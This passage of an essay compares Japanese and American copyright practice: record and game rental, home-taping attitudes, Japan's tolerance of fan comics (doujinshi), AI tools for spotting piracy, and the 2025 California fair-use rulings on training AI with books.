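A later dispute was about foreign recordings made before 1971, many of which Japanese companies could legally copy and sell. DeFrance cites an estimate of six million copies a year. The American government threatened trade sanctions and said it would take Japan to the World Trade Organization, and in 1997 Japan agreed to protect older foreign recordings for 50 years. Yet the United States had only protected sound recordings under federal copyright law since 1972, while Japan had protected them since 1934. DeFrance adds that even after the settlement, American law protected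 Japanese recordings only from 1962 onwards, while Japanese law protected American ones from 1947. The American position is better explained by the country's large music exports than by a long-held principle about copying.

### Game rental, the other way round

Japan restricted video game rental more strictly than the United States did. *The Act Partially Amending the Copyright Act* explains that the Japanese lending right of 1984 also covered software for personal computers. The law treats a game company as an author, and an author's right to refuse rental does not become a right to payment after a year. Songwriters have the same right, but their society, JASRAC, licensed the record rental shops. Game companies had no such arrangement, and Kotaku, a games news site, reports that Japanese shops sell games new or used but do not rent them out.

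According to Kotaku, most Japanese computer shops rented out games in about 1983, but they usually removed the copy protection and rented out pirated copies, which customers then copied again. Game companies lobbied for the 1984 amendment alongside the record industry. If this account is right, the game shops were in a much weaker political position than the record shops, which at least bought the records they rented out.

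Game companies later also tried to stop shops from selling used games. Japanese law gives film companies a distribution right over copies of their films, which lawmakers designed for prints lent to one cinema after another. Capcom, Konami and other companies argued that this right covered their games because games were legally films. The lower courts reached opposite conclusions, as Rosen (2003) describes in *New Video Game*. The Tokyo District Court thought a game could not be a film, because each player sees something different. The Osaka District Court thought it could, because the game's creator had decided in advance everything a player could see.

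In *Case to seek injunction against infringement copyright* (2002), the Supreme Court of Japan accepted that the games were films but still allowed their resale. It held that a company has been able to earn its money from a copy once it has sold that copy to the public, and has no claim to a "double benefit" when the buyer resells it. This is essentially the American first-sale rule. The court also refused the companies' request to stop rental, because nobody had proved that the shops were renting out games. A Japanese teenager could therefore rent a CD or buy a used game, but could not rent a game. A single national attitude to copying is unlikely to explain all three results.

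In the United States, video shops began renting out Nintendo cartridges in the late 1980s under the first-sale rule. Makers of personal computer software, including Microsoft, were then asking Congress for the kind of rental control that record companies had won. The video dealers' association agreed not to oppose them if console games stayed out of the bill. Nintendo objected and proposed a ban on rentals for the first year after release, much like the Japanese rule for records, but failed to persuade Congress.

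Nintendo also sued Blockbuster, the largest video chain, in August 1989. Renting out the games was legal, so Nintendo instead accused Blockbuster of photocopying the instruction manuals. Blockbuster agreed within about a week to stop copying them. The companies settled the following year, and game rental continued.

Congress passed the Computer Software Rental Amendments Act in 1990. It restricts the rental of computer programs but exempts programs for machines designed to play video games. The Entertainment Merchants Association's *A History of Home Video and Video Game Retailing* dates this "Nintendo Exception" to 1 December 1990. In 2003 Rosen described game rental as a mainstay of American entertainment.

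Adachi and Fedrick do not discuss games, but their timing explanation fits them reasonably well. The Japanese lending right took effect in January 1985, when home consoles were still fairly new. By the time Congress acted, Blockbuster was earning an estimated $150 million a year from game rental and the dealers had an organised lobby. The explanation does not fit perfectly because, according to Kotaku, game rental was already common in Japanese computer shops before the law changed.

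The ease of copying also mattered. The video dealers told Congress that cartridges did not need protection because customers could hardly copy them. Congress restricted the rental of records and computer disks, which people often copied, but not the rental of cartridges or video cassettes. In the Office of Technology Assessment's survey, only 12 per cent of people with a video recorder had copied a video cassette in the past year. But ease of copying cannot explain the outcome in Japan, where nearly everyone who rented a record taped it and the shops stayed open.

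Trade may also have played a part. Japan first left American record companies without control over rental, and Congress later did the same to Nintendo, which had about 80 per cent of the American game market. But the American exception applied to console games from any country, and Congress had a practical reason for it, since cartridges were hard to copy. The exception was also a deal between two American lobbies, which is another reason to be cautious about calling it retaliation.

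### The dispute over digital audio tape

In 1986 Japanese and European manufacturers announced that they would sell digital audio tape (DAT) recorders in the United States. DAT let people make digital copies of music at home, as the MiniDisc did a few years later.

Stanley Gortikov, the president of the RIAA, responded with "An Open Letter to Japan" in the trade magazine *Billboard*. "An 'assassination' is in the making," he wrote, naming Japanese equipment makers as the assailants. He also pointed to Japan's record rental shops, as The Bulwark's *When American Record Companies Hated Japan* recounts. The article notes that American public libraries also lent records and that DAT machines were too expensive for most home tapers.

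The dispute set the electronics industry against the record industry in both countries, though Gortikov presented it as one between the countries themselves. American electronics companies defended home taping in Washington, and Japanese record companies had fought the rental shops for years. Sony soon belonged to both industries, because it bought CBS Records, one of the main opponents of DAT.

Congress eventually passed a law that benefited both industries. Senator Dennis DeConcini introduced the Audio Home Recording Act in August 1991. He told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1991), that 28 senators had already joined him as sponsors. The act became law in October 1992. It required digital audio recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies, and their makers and importers had to pay a levy on recorders and blank media. In return,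 copyright owners could not sue consumers who used the machines to copy music non-commercially.

Japan adopted its own levy on digital recorders two months later. The two countries had made opposite decisions on rental in 1984, but they now had similar rules on digital home copying. In both, people soon began copying music with devices the rules did not cover. Computer makers had persuaded Congress to leave computer drives out of the copy-control rules, and within a few years people were copying CDs on computers, while Japan's levy did not apply to the iPod.

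### What Americans thought of home taping

It was less clear in the United States whether home taping was legal than in Japan, where the statute plainly allowed it. A congressional committee wrote in 1971 that people could tape music at home, but Congress did not repeat this when it rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976. Record companies called home taping infringement, while electronics companies said it was lawful. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that recording a television broadcast to watch later could be fair use, but it did not rule on music.

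Many Americans still taped music. The Office of Technology Assessment surveyed 1,501 people aged ten and over in late 1988 and found that four in ten had taped music in the past year, about twice the share of a decade earlier. It also asked them to rate several kinds of copying from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 7 (perfectly acceptable). The table counts ratings of 5 to 7 as acceptable and 1 to 3 as unacceptable.

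| Copying a record, cassette or CD that you own | Result |
|---|---|
| For your own use | 75 per cent acceptable |
| To give to a friend | 63 per cent acceptable |
| To sell | 76 per cent unacceptable |

People who never taped music were less tolerant of copying, but on average even they found it acceptable to copy one's own records and were close to neutral about making copies for friends. About three-quarters of the public said they knew little or nothing about how copyright applied to taping, but people who felt well informed were no less likely to tape.

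Most respondents also opposed the remedies the music industry wanted. Fifty-six per cent thought it unfair to build recorders that could not copy commercial recordings, and 57 per cent thought a proposed fee to compensate copyright owners was unfair. Attitudes to a levy may depend on who asks and how. In Canada, a survey for music industry groups found strong support for compensating copyright owners, and those who taped the most were in favour of a levy on blank tapes.

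The American figures are some of the best evidence in this history of what people thought was right. Most Americans objected to making money from copies, but the figures do not show that the public regarded private copying as theft. No comparable Japanese survey from those years shows whether teenagers who rented CDs were more relaxed about copying.

From 1999, Napster users could copy songs for free from strangers' computers. They were not selling anything, but they were doing far more than taping an album for a friend. American courts found that the service infringed copyright. No question in the 1988 survey described anything like Napster, so the survey cannot show what the public thought of it.

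### Did the American industry miss its chance?

Smith argues that the American record industry could have avoided the Napster era by adopting licensed rental, as Japan did. Rental would have given young people cheap access to music and paid musicians at least something. Smith also credits rental with keeping CD sales strong in Japan, where Tower Records was still thriving in 2019, long after its American shops had closed.

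The strongest point in his favour is that the 1984 amendment let the companies license rental shops on whatever terms they liked, and they did not develop such a trade. They may also have overestimated the risk. The Office of Technology Assessment asked people about the last time they had taped a record, cassette or CD. In 57 per cent of cases they could have bought the music, in 49 per cent of those they said they would have, and in 77 per cent of those the purchase would have been an extra one. Multiplied together, these figures imply that at most 22 per cent of tapings replaced a sale. The real share was probably lower, since people often say they would buy things that they would not. A fee on some of the other tapings would have been extra income.

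However, rental would have covered only part of that taping. Most Americans who taped records copied ones they already owned, often to play in the car, and about a fifth copied a borrowed record or made a copy for a friend. The Japanese fees were also not large compared with the value of the records that Japanese companies produced.

Japan's later experience also counts against Smith's argument. The Japanese album market shrank by more than half between 2000 and 2010, although rental shops were still common. Smith offers no evidence that rental limited this decline or reduced illegal downloading. Fixed retail prices and fans who collect CDs may explain just as well why Japanese record stores survived. A licensed rental shop in Iowa would have had to charge a few dollars for an album that Napster users could download for free at home.

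A narrower version of Smith's argument is more convincing. Rental shops had shown that many young people would pay a small amount to hear a lot of music they did not need to own, which is roughly what streaming services later sold. American record companies could have tried rental in 1985 and set their own prices and waiting periods.

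## Fan comics in Japan and the limits of tolerance

Japanese fans who draw and sell comics about other people's characters usually have no licence and pay nothing, unlike the country's record rental shops, which after 1984 could legally rent out albums and paid to do so. The fans still sell their comics openly to hundreds of thousands of customers.

Fan comics are a kind of doujinshi, which are magazines and books that people with a shared interest publish themselves. Some doujinshi are entirely original, but many others borrow the heroes of a popular series and change their story, for example by adding a love affair. The exception for private copying does not protect these artists because they sell to the public. They also cannot rely on fair use, which Japan debated and decided not to adopt, as *Do We Need to Introduce Fair Use Regulations in Japan* recounts.

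### Comic Market

The best-known place to buy doujinshi is Comic Market, or Comiket, a fair in Tokyo that normally takes place twice a year. A Meiji University chronology (2019) records 32 selling groups and about 700 people at the first one, in December 1975. Around nine in ten were schoolgirls who read girls' comics.

About 260,000 people came to the fair over two days in August 2026, according to *最大同人展C108兩日狂吸26萬人 粉絲冒雨排隊壯觀人潮曝光* (楊, 2026). There were about 23,000 spaces for selling groups, which fans call circles, and a record 121 companies had stands. About 300,000 people came in December 2025, and attendance peaked at about 750,000 in December 2019, when the fair lasted four days.

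Ziegler (2026) argues in *Japans Comiket verliert ihren Einfluss in der Doujinshi-Szene* that Comiket no longer has the standing it once had among fans. Attendance figures are poor evidence for this, because the fair has been shorter and has lacked space. Cayanan reports in *Comic Market 107 Draws 300,000 Across 2 Days on 50th Anniversary* that three halls were closed for renovation in December 2025, and there were about 6,000 fewer spaces than the winter before. In their catalogue, the organisers say they received more than 30,000 applications for that event and apologise to the many circles they turned away (Comiket, 2025).

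Copyright owners almost certainly know about all this. Some of the best-selling doujinshi use characters from well-known comics, cartoons and games, and specialist shops in Tokyo sell them all year round, as Furusato (2021) describes in *Derivative Content and Property Rights*.

### Why owners rarely sue

Salil Mehra, the law professor who wrote about the iPod levy, tried to explain this in *Copyright and Comics in Japan* (2002). Mehra thought copyright owners could clearly win lawsuits against the artists and against the fairs and bookshops that help them sell. Yet such suits were rare because, Mehra argued, they were not worth bringing. *Legalities of Doujinshi* (Alexander, 2003) set out the argument for fans.

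Japanese courts tended to award only a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost. Suppose a circle sells 300 copies of a comic at 500 yen each and a court sets the royalty at 10 per cent. The copyright owner would win 15,000 yen, far less than a lawyer costs, and many of the artists could not pay more. An American owner who has registered a work in time can instead ask for statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, without proving a loss. A Japanese owner who sued would also risk damaging its reputation among the fans who buy the original.

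Mehra also argues that the whole industry gains when nobody sues. Fan comics give beginners practice and an audience, and some of those beginners become professionals. CLAMP, a group of artists whose comics have sold in the millions, started as a doujinshi circle. But a new artist who learned to draw by copying one publisher's characters may end up working for another, so each publisher has a reason to stop fans from copying its own characters while relying on other publishers to allow it. If every publisher did this, beginners would lose that training. Mehra thinks Japan's weak legal remedies happened to solve this collective action problem by making lawsuits unprofitable for individual owners.

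This explains the small cases better than the large ones. Some of the bookshops that sell doujinshi belong to publicly listed companies, which could certainly pay damages. A copyright owner who only wants the sales to stop can also ask for an injunction, however low the damages are. Mehra reports that many observers believe in the benefit to the industry, but it is hard to measure because nobody can know how Japanese comics would have developed under stricter enforcement.

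*Copyright infringement as user innovation* (Arai and Kinukawa, 2014) offers an economic model that treats fan comics as user innovation, in which customers develop a product further themselves. If a fan comic keeps readers interested in a series between volumes, the series' copyright owner may gain from leaving it alone even when a lawsuit would be cheap. Higher damages should therefore lead to more lawsuits if Mehra is right, but should make little difference if owners are profiting from the copying. Arai and Kinukawa had no original data to test this.

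There is also a more cultural explanation. *Do We Need to Introduce Fair Use Regulations in Japan* describes entertainment companies that voluntarily weaken their own rights so that fans can make and spread new works. On this view, characters gradually become independent of the stories they came from, and owners accept it. But a company may give up some control simply because making its characters more popular is good for business, so its behaviour is weak evidence of its beliefs.

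Copyright ownership may also matter. *An alternative universe* notes that Japanese comic artists keep their copyright, whereas in the American industry companies such as Disney hold it. An artist who once sold fan comics may be less inclined to sue than a corporate legal department. This could explain some of the tolerance in comics, but not in video games, where companies usually own the characters.

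### When owners have acted

In January 1999 police arrested a woman who had sold a pornographic Pokémon doujinshi by post, after Nintendo and its partners complained. She was fined 100,000 yen. Nintendo objected that the comic would damage the image of characters that small children loved. The arrest alarmed other doujinshi circles because pornographic doujinshi were common and copyright owners had left most of them alone.

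The owners of *Doraemon*, a children's comic about a robot cat from the future, acted against a fan comic for other reasons. The creator of *Doraemon* died in 1996 without drawing an ending. In 2005 a fan artist published one, in which the cat's battery runs out and the boy who loves him grows up to become an engineer and repair him. The drawings were so close to the original that some readers mistook the story for the real last episode. The artist sold about 13,000 copies, while many circles print a few hundred or fewer. After the publisher Shogakukan and the creator's company objected, the artist apologised, stopped selling the comic and handed over part of the proceeds.

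Fans could infer from these cases that they should keep print runs small, avoid confusing readers and not damage a character's reputation. But these unwritten conditions are only a guess at what owners will tolerate. Thousands of pornographic doujinshi presumably damage characters' reputations, and nobody has announced how many copies is too many. An owner may also be stricter about a character for children than about one for adults.

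Fans enforce a related rule themselves. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in *Free Culture* (2004) that doujinshi artists must add something to the original, and that committees at fairs reject plain copies. A University of Illinois page summarises his explanation of the doujinshi market.

Doujinshi artists can also be strict about their own work. One of them sued the operators of a website that had posted her fan comics without permission. The operators argued that she had no right to complain because she was an infringer herself. In October 2020 the Intellectual Property High Court rejected this defence and awarded her about 2.2 million yen. It found that the operators had not shown exactly which protected drawings she had copied, and that her own contribution deserved protection in any case. The judgment also weakens Mehra's premise that copyright owners could easily win,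 because some fan comics may borrow only the idea of a character and so not infringe.

Some rights holders outside Japan also leave fans alone until they go too far. American film studios had tolerated amateur *Star Trek* films for decades when Paramount and CBS sued the makers of one, *Axanar*, in 2015. The makers had raised more than a million dollars from fans. The studios then published guidelines for fan films they would not object to, with limits on length and fundraising. Japan stands out more for the size and openness of its trade in fan comics than for the idea behind it.

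### Prosecution without a complaint

Until the end of 2018, the Japanese authorities could generally act against copyright infringement only after the owner complained. World IP Review's *Japan considers manga protection measures* mentions this rule in connection with pirated translations. Fan artists depended on it, because an owner who did not mind a fan comic could protect its artist from prosecution by not complaining.

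The Trans-Pacific Partnership required its members to let the authorities prosecute commercial-scale copyright piracy on their own initiative. Fans feared that the police could then start a case the owner did not want, perhaps after a tip from a stranger with a grudge. But the treaty also let countries limit this power to copying that affects the owner's ability to exploit the work in the market, and Japan did so.

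The amendment that took effect on 30 December 2018 lets prosecutors act without a complaint only if a case meets three conditions:

- The copier must be seeking payment for the infringement, or intending to harm the owner's profits.
- The copier must distribute or transmit the work in its original form, or copy it in that form in order to do so.
- The work must be one that the owner offers to the public for money, and the copying must unreasonably harm the profits the owner could expect from it.

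A site that posts scans of this week's comic magazine to earn advertising money can meet all three conditions. A fan who redraws the magazine's hero in a new story does not meet the second, even if she makes a profit. The government confirmed that prosecuting someone for selling ordinary fan comics at Comic Market would still require a complaint. Comiket's organisers recall the episode with some pride, and credit the many people who came to understand the value of doujinshi and supported them.

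The Diet left it to copyright owners to decide whether to tolerate fan comics (doujinshi). It created no new right for either side, as it had for record rental, and it did not make fan comics legal, so an owner can still complain or sue.

### Strictness about other copying

Japanese copyright owners and prosecutors are much less tolerant of people who distribute the original work. Mehra's *Software as Crime* finds that criminal copyright enforcement was rare in Japan and the United States before file sharing, and that file sharing led Japan to use criminal law even against people who helped others infringe. In 2004 police arrested the programmer who wrote Winny, a popular Japanese file-sharing program. A court convicted him in 2006, but he won on appeal, and the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in 2011.

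Later cases went better for the owners. During the pandemic, "fast movies" became popular on YouTube. These videos used clips and narration to tell a film's whole plot in about ten minutes. In November 2021 the Sendai District Court gave three makers of fast movies suspended prison sentences. A year later a Tokyo court ordered two of them to pay film companies 500 million yen, after valuing each view at 200 yen. The court did not treat the videos as harmless tributes, even though the makers had written their own narration and viewers did not see the whole film.

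The comics publishers' main target was Manga-Mura, a website that let people read pirated comics for free. Its operator, Romi Hoshino, was sentenced to three years in prison in 2021. Three publishers also sued him for 1.9 billion yen, and in 2024 a court awarded them about 1.7 billion, based on their estimated losses from the site. *Litigation 2025* (Yamamoto, Vinas and colleagues, 2025) describes the award as the largest for copyright infringement. The appeal failed that July.

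These sums show that Japanese damages are no longer always small, and the publishers have not responded by taking action against fan comics. That fits Arai and Kinukawa's explanation slightly better than Mehra's. It does not fully test either one, though, since the sums were large only because the audiences were large, and a circle with 300 readers would still owe very little.

Foreign sales give publishers another reason to be strict. The trade ministry set up an anti-piracy campaign, the Manga Anime Guardians Project, as the global market became a significant source of profit, according to *Japanese Anime and Manga Copyright Reform*. The trade explanation roughly predicts this, but it does not explain why a country with so much to export tolerates fan comics. Owners seem to care less about how much someone has copied than about whether the result replaces the original.

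JASRAC, the composers' society, has been strict even where nobody was pirating anything, claiming fees for the music that teachers and pupils play during lessons at commercial music schools. The schools refused and went to court. Copyright covers playing music for the purpose of letting others hear it directly, and the Intellectual Property High Court held that a teacher who demonstrates a piece has that purpose. In October 2022 the Supreme Court left JASRAC free to seek fees for the teachers' playing but not for the pupils', as Vogel explains in *Narrow Copyright Designation in Japanese Music Schools*.

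JASRAC had compared the pupils to karaoke customers, whose singing the bar must pay for. The High Court replied that a karaoke bar does much more than provide a room, because it supplies the equipment that makes the singing possible. Vogel finds this unconvincing, since both businesses control what happens on their premises and earn money from it. The schools could also pass either kind of fee on to pupils. Vogel thinks an open-ended defence such as fair use would have let the courts ask more simply whether the purpose was educational.

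JASRAC's claim against violin lessons suggests that Japan as a whole is not indifferent to copying. But JASRAC is in a different position from a comics publisher, which can decide that one fan comic is good publicity. JASRAC collects royalties for thousands of composers and has little to gain from making exceptions.

### Permission that can be withdrawn

The owners of *Doraemon* cared whether a fan comic sold 300 copies or 13,000, which they would have had no reason to do if they saw nothing wrong with copying. Most fan comics that infringe copyright are tolerated infringement, which means that the owner knows about the copying, could object and for now does not. The owner's silence doesn't give the artist a right to continue, or give other people a right to copy in other ways. Japanese illustrators who accept fan comics and object to AI training are therefore not contradicting themselves.

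Tolerance has also depended partly on how hard it is to find and pursue copiers, and AI is making that easier. In November 2026 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs was testing an AI agent that looks for pirated comics and animation online. *Japanese government develops AI agent to crack down on anime and manga* (Đorđe P, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the sites it flagged were illegal, while ANMTV's *Japão testa IA para identificar sites de pirataria de animes e mangás* gives a figure of up to 94 per cent of the suspect addresses analysed. Neither figure shows how many pirate sites the agent missed. The agency plans to add automated takedown requests, according to *Japan will mit KI-Agenten gegen Raubkopien von Manga und Anime vorgehen* (Ziegler, 2026). Mistakes would then matter more, even if they were rare, because a fan artist could receive a demand that no copyright owner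 had decided to send.

The agency is looking for pirated originals, but private companies are already looking for altered characters. On 4 November 2026 the Japanese company E-Guardian began offering copyright owners a trial version of a service that searches 18 countries and regions for pictures and videos of their characters altered with generative AI. Branc's *イー・ガーディアン、生成AIによるキャラクターの無断改変を監視する「IP悪用AI監視ソリューション」β版を提供開始* (2026) reports that the service rates the risk of each case, helps with takedown requests and helps owners decide which fan works to allow. If such services become cheap, owners will find it easier to enforce conditions they have so far left vague, and it should become clearer how much of their tolerance was due to the cost of enforcement.

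## The American and British argument that AI training is theft

Japanese publishers who tolerate a fan comic usually know about it and could object. Many American and British authors had no such choice about AI training, because they found out only after companies had copied their books. Many now call it theft, although the word did not appear in one of their largest protests.

In October 2024 Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer who had held senior jobs at AI and music companies, published a one-sentence statement for creators to sign. The statement, quoted in the British Copyright Council's *BCC signs global AI statement*, calls unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". Musicians from ABBA, Radiohead and the Cure signed it, as did the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actor Julianne Moore, according to Fortune's *AI sparks backlash from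 ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024). Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI training harms creators and society, argues AI pioneer* puts the eventual total at nearly 50,000 signatures.

Later campaigns were blunter. In January 2026, the American "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign called AI training a "massive rip-off" that endangers American jobs and cultural influence, in a text printed by the musicians' union magazine Allegro as *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026). That March, thousands of authors published a book at the London Book Fair that contained only a list of their names. *Don’t Steal This Book* (Mouriquand, 2026) quotes the back cover: "The UK government must not legalise book theft to benefit AI companies." The American illustrator Molly Crabapple had already helped write an open letter in 2023 that described AI image generators as a historic art heist, so the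 stronger wording does not show that creators had become angrier.

Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) reports that the American campaigners want AI companies to seek licences, as some already do, and want creators to be able to keep their work out of training. Together these demands amount to an exclusive right, so the word "theft" suits this campaign better than it suited the Australian union that asked for payment and an opt-out.

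### The complaints behind the word

The campaigners use "theft" for at least five complaints. They say that AI companies did not ask creators for permission, pay them or credit them, that the companies sell products that compete with them, and that in some cases they copied from pirate websites. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company could buy every book it copies without asking its author for permission.

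The complaint about consent is largely accurate. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a dataset for training models on pictures and text. Website owners can post a file asking automated crawlers to stay away, but some crawlers ignore it, and others pretend to be bots that face fewer restrictions. Hutiri and colleagues work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns music and films, but this evidence comes from other researchers. AI companies reply that the material was publicly available. But an illustrator who puts a picture online for people to look at has not obviously agreed to anything more, although the law requires her permission only if no exception applies.

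AI companies have paid some copyright owners. The American campaigners cite many licensing agreements as proof that licensing is practical. But few of the terms are public, and the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that this makes the effect of the deals hard to assess.

On their website, the British authors demand that AI companies "pay for books, like everyone else". Everyone else, however, pays for a copy and then learns from it for free. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did buy millions of printed books, which it took apart and scanned. Many were second-hand, so their authors earned nothing from the sale. The authors at the book fair presumably want a licence fee rather than just the price of a copy.

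Credit seems to matter less to creators than payment or consent. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers about the use of their work in training. All of them wanted payment and almost all wanted to be asked, but only some wanted credit. One writer thought nobody would know her name anyway. Some employees thought the credit belonged to their company, and others did not want their names attached to whatever a stranger might generate.

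Whether AI output competes with human work is partly an empirical question. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked three AI models and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and 131 ordinary readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

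When the models worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples, the expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained AI further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62 per cent of the time. The ordinary readers preferred the AI writing throughout. In interviews, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

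The experts thought the AI's imitations of an author were poor until it was trained on that author's own books, after which they often preferred its imitations to a skilled human's. This partly supports the complaint about competition. However, readers don't buy novels by comparing two anonymous passages of about a page, and further training on one author's books is different from general training on millions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also cite research by Erickson on firms where AI had changed what creative staff did without replacing them.

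The complaint about piracy is the best documented. Anthropic downloaded about five million books from LibGen and two million from Pirate Library Mirror, both of which share books without permission. Downloading a pirated novel instead of buying it is closer to what most people mean by theft than learning from a book one has bought.

### Can copying be theft?

The moral argument that AI training is theft usually starts from labour. Kyi and colleagues trace it to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who thought that people own their labour and so acquire a right to what they make with it. On this view, an author who spends five years on a novel has earned the right to decide who profits from it. A company that copies the novel to build a product benefits from her work without her agreement.

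Critics reply that the author still has her novel after a company copies it, whereas the victim of a bicycle theft no longer has the bicycle. Locke himself allowed people to claim things from nature only if they left enough for others, and a novel doesn't run out however many people use it. Defenders of the theft argument answer that the author also had the right to refuse copies or charge for them, and that this right is worth less once a company has copied her book without asking. That answer is sound if her right covers AI training, but the two sides disagree about whether it does.

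Labour alone does not create copyright in American law either. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a publisher had no copyright in the names and numbers in a telephone directory, however much work it took to collect them, because listing them alphabetically involved no originality.

The Supreme Court considered whether copyright infringement is theft in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling had helped to make and sell bootleg Elvis Presley records without paying the owners of the songs. Besides copyright infringement, prosecutors charged him with moving stolen goods across state lines, under a statute covering property "stolen, converted or taken by fraud". Nobody had stolen the discs themselves, but the government argued that the unlicensed music on them made them stolen goods.

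The court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that infringement "does not easily equate with theft, conversion, or fraud". He reasoned that an infringer violates the owner's right but does not take physical control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. He added that Congress had set separate, carefully graded penalties for copyright offences, so it had probably not meant prosecutors to use the stolen goods law instead. Dowling's bootlegging was still a crime, and he had not appealed against his copyright convictions.

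*Dowling* is a good answer to the claim that infringement is legally the same as theft. But the court was interpreting one criminal statute, and it did not decide how people should talk about copying. American officials have often talked about it as theft. Congress named a 1997 law on online copying the No Electronic Theft Act. In 2005, in a case about the file-sharing services that followed Napster, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that deliberate unlawful copying is "no less an unlawful taking of property than garden-variety theft". But his comparison covers only unlawful copying, and American courts have not settled whether AI training is unlawful.

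### Learning from other people's books

Human writers also learn from books without being called thieves. In *Fair Learning* (2021), the American law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that machines should generally have the same freedom. Developers who copy whole works often want only the unprotected facts, ideas and patterns in them, and Lemley and Casey would normally treat such copying as fair use. They were less sympathetic to developers who want the expression itself, for example to produce a substitute for a particular songwriter's songs.

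The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning in its 2025 study. It pointed out that a student is not allowed to copy every book in the library to educate herself, and that people remember what they read only imperfectly. Scale matters too, because a novelist who learned her craft from Toni Morrison might publish a rival book every few years, while the users of an AI model can produce thousands in a week.

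The point about scale is serious, but "theft" is a poor word for it. Stealing one bicycle is already theft, and stealing a thousand is the same offence repeated. If learning from ten novels is harmless but training on a million is wrong, the wrong lies mostly in the later effect on the market, which makes it more like unfair competition.

Style causes a similar difficulty. Hutiri and colleagues think many artists' objections to AI are essentially about the use of their likeness and signature style, and copyright is unlikely to protect either. Some scholars would extend copyright a little. Sobel, quoted by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, argues that an artist's choices may be protectable in combination even when none is protectable alone.

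Liang and Lu suggest that an output infringes a work if the AI could not have produced that output without the work in its training data. This test avoids the need to define style. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, each work is a point in space, and the AI can produce anything that lies between existing points. Removing a typical detective novel changes little, because the AI can produce the same outputs from similar novels nearby, but some outputs become impossible if a very unusual novel at the edge is removed.

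They prove that if very unusual works are exponentially rare, the share of outputs that depend on any single work falls towards zero as the collection grows. If unusual works are more common than that, some dependence may remain however large the collection gets. The test could therefore protect a few highly original authors and hardly anyone else. But the test removes only one work at a time. An AI company would barely notice if one crime writer withdrew her books, but it would have a serious problem if all crime writers did. Writers who want to be paid for training so have good reason to bargain as a group, as composers have long done through collecting societies.

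### The two California rulings of June 2025

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within two days of each other. Both found that the training in their cases was fair use, mainly because it was highly "transformative", meaning it used the books for a new purpose. Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* explains that people read books for entertainment or education, whereas the companies used them to build a general tool for producing text. But the judges disagreed about almost everything else that matters to authors.

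Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June. Three authors had sued the company, and he divided its copying into three parts, which Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) reproduces from the ruling:

- Training Claude on the books was fair use.
- Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because it only replaced each paper copy with a more convenient digital one.
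- Anthropic had no right to keep pirated books in a permanent central library.

Alsup accepted the comparison with human learning. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes him as writing that Anthropic's models used the books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", to create something different. The authors had not claimed that Claude's output reproduced their work. They worried that it would help people write competing books, and Alsup thought they might as well object to "training schoolchildren to write well", according to *Key fair use ruling clarifies when books can be used*.

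On 25 June, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case that 13 authors had brought against Meta. He asked whether it is illegal to train AI on protected works without permission or payment, and wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". He reasoned that copyright exists to preserve the incentive for people to create, and that generative AI could weaken that incentive by flooding the market with songs, articles and books made in a fraction of the usual time, even if none of them copies an existing work. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case* reports that he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren on the grounds that no child can help millions of people produce rival books.

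Meta still won, because the 13 authors had barely argued market dilution. They argued mainly that Meta's model could reproduce parts of their books and that they had lost licence fees for training. But tests had extracted only short snippets, and Chhabria considered the argument about fees circular, since authors lose a fee only if they were entitled to charge one. He described their evidence of dilution as "so weak that it does not move the needle" (quoted in Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models*, 2025).

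The Authors Guild (2025), which represents American writers, said that Meta had won "only on technical grounds". That reading is generous to the authors who sued, because Chhabria thought market harm was the most important question in the case and they presented almost no evidence of it. But AI companies can't take much comfort from the ruling either, since he more or less told the next group of authors what evidence to bring. Chakrabarty and Dhillon present their experiment as relevant to the question of market harm.

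The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify downloading a pirated book it could have bought, even if it used the book to train a model and deleted the file at once. He did not have to rule on this, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them, according to the extracts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that Chhabria thought Meta's use of pirate libraries did not defeat its defence, because the downloads ultimately served a transformative purpose and the authors had not shown that the downloading caused significant harm.

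Neither of the two decisions binds other judges. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) warns against treating them as a general victory for AI companies, as some press reports did, because each judge ruled narrowly on the facts before him and about 40 similar cases had been filed by then.

### Pirated books, legal summaries and the cases still pending

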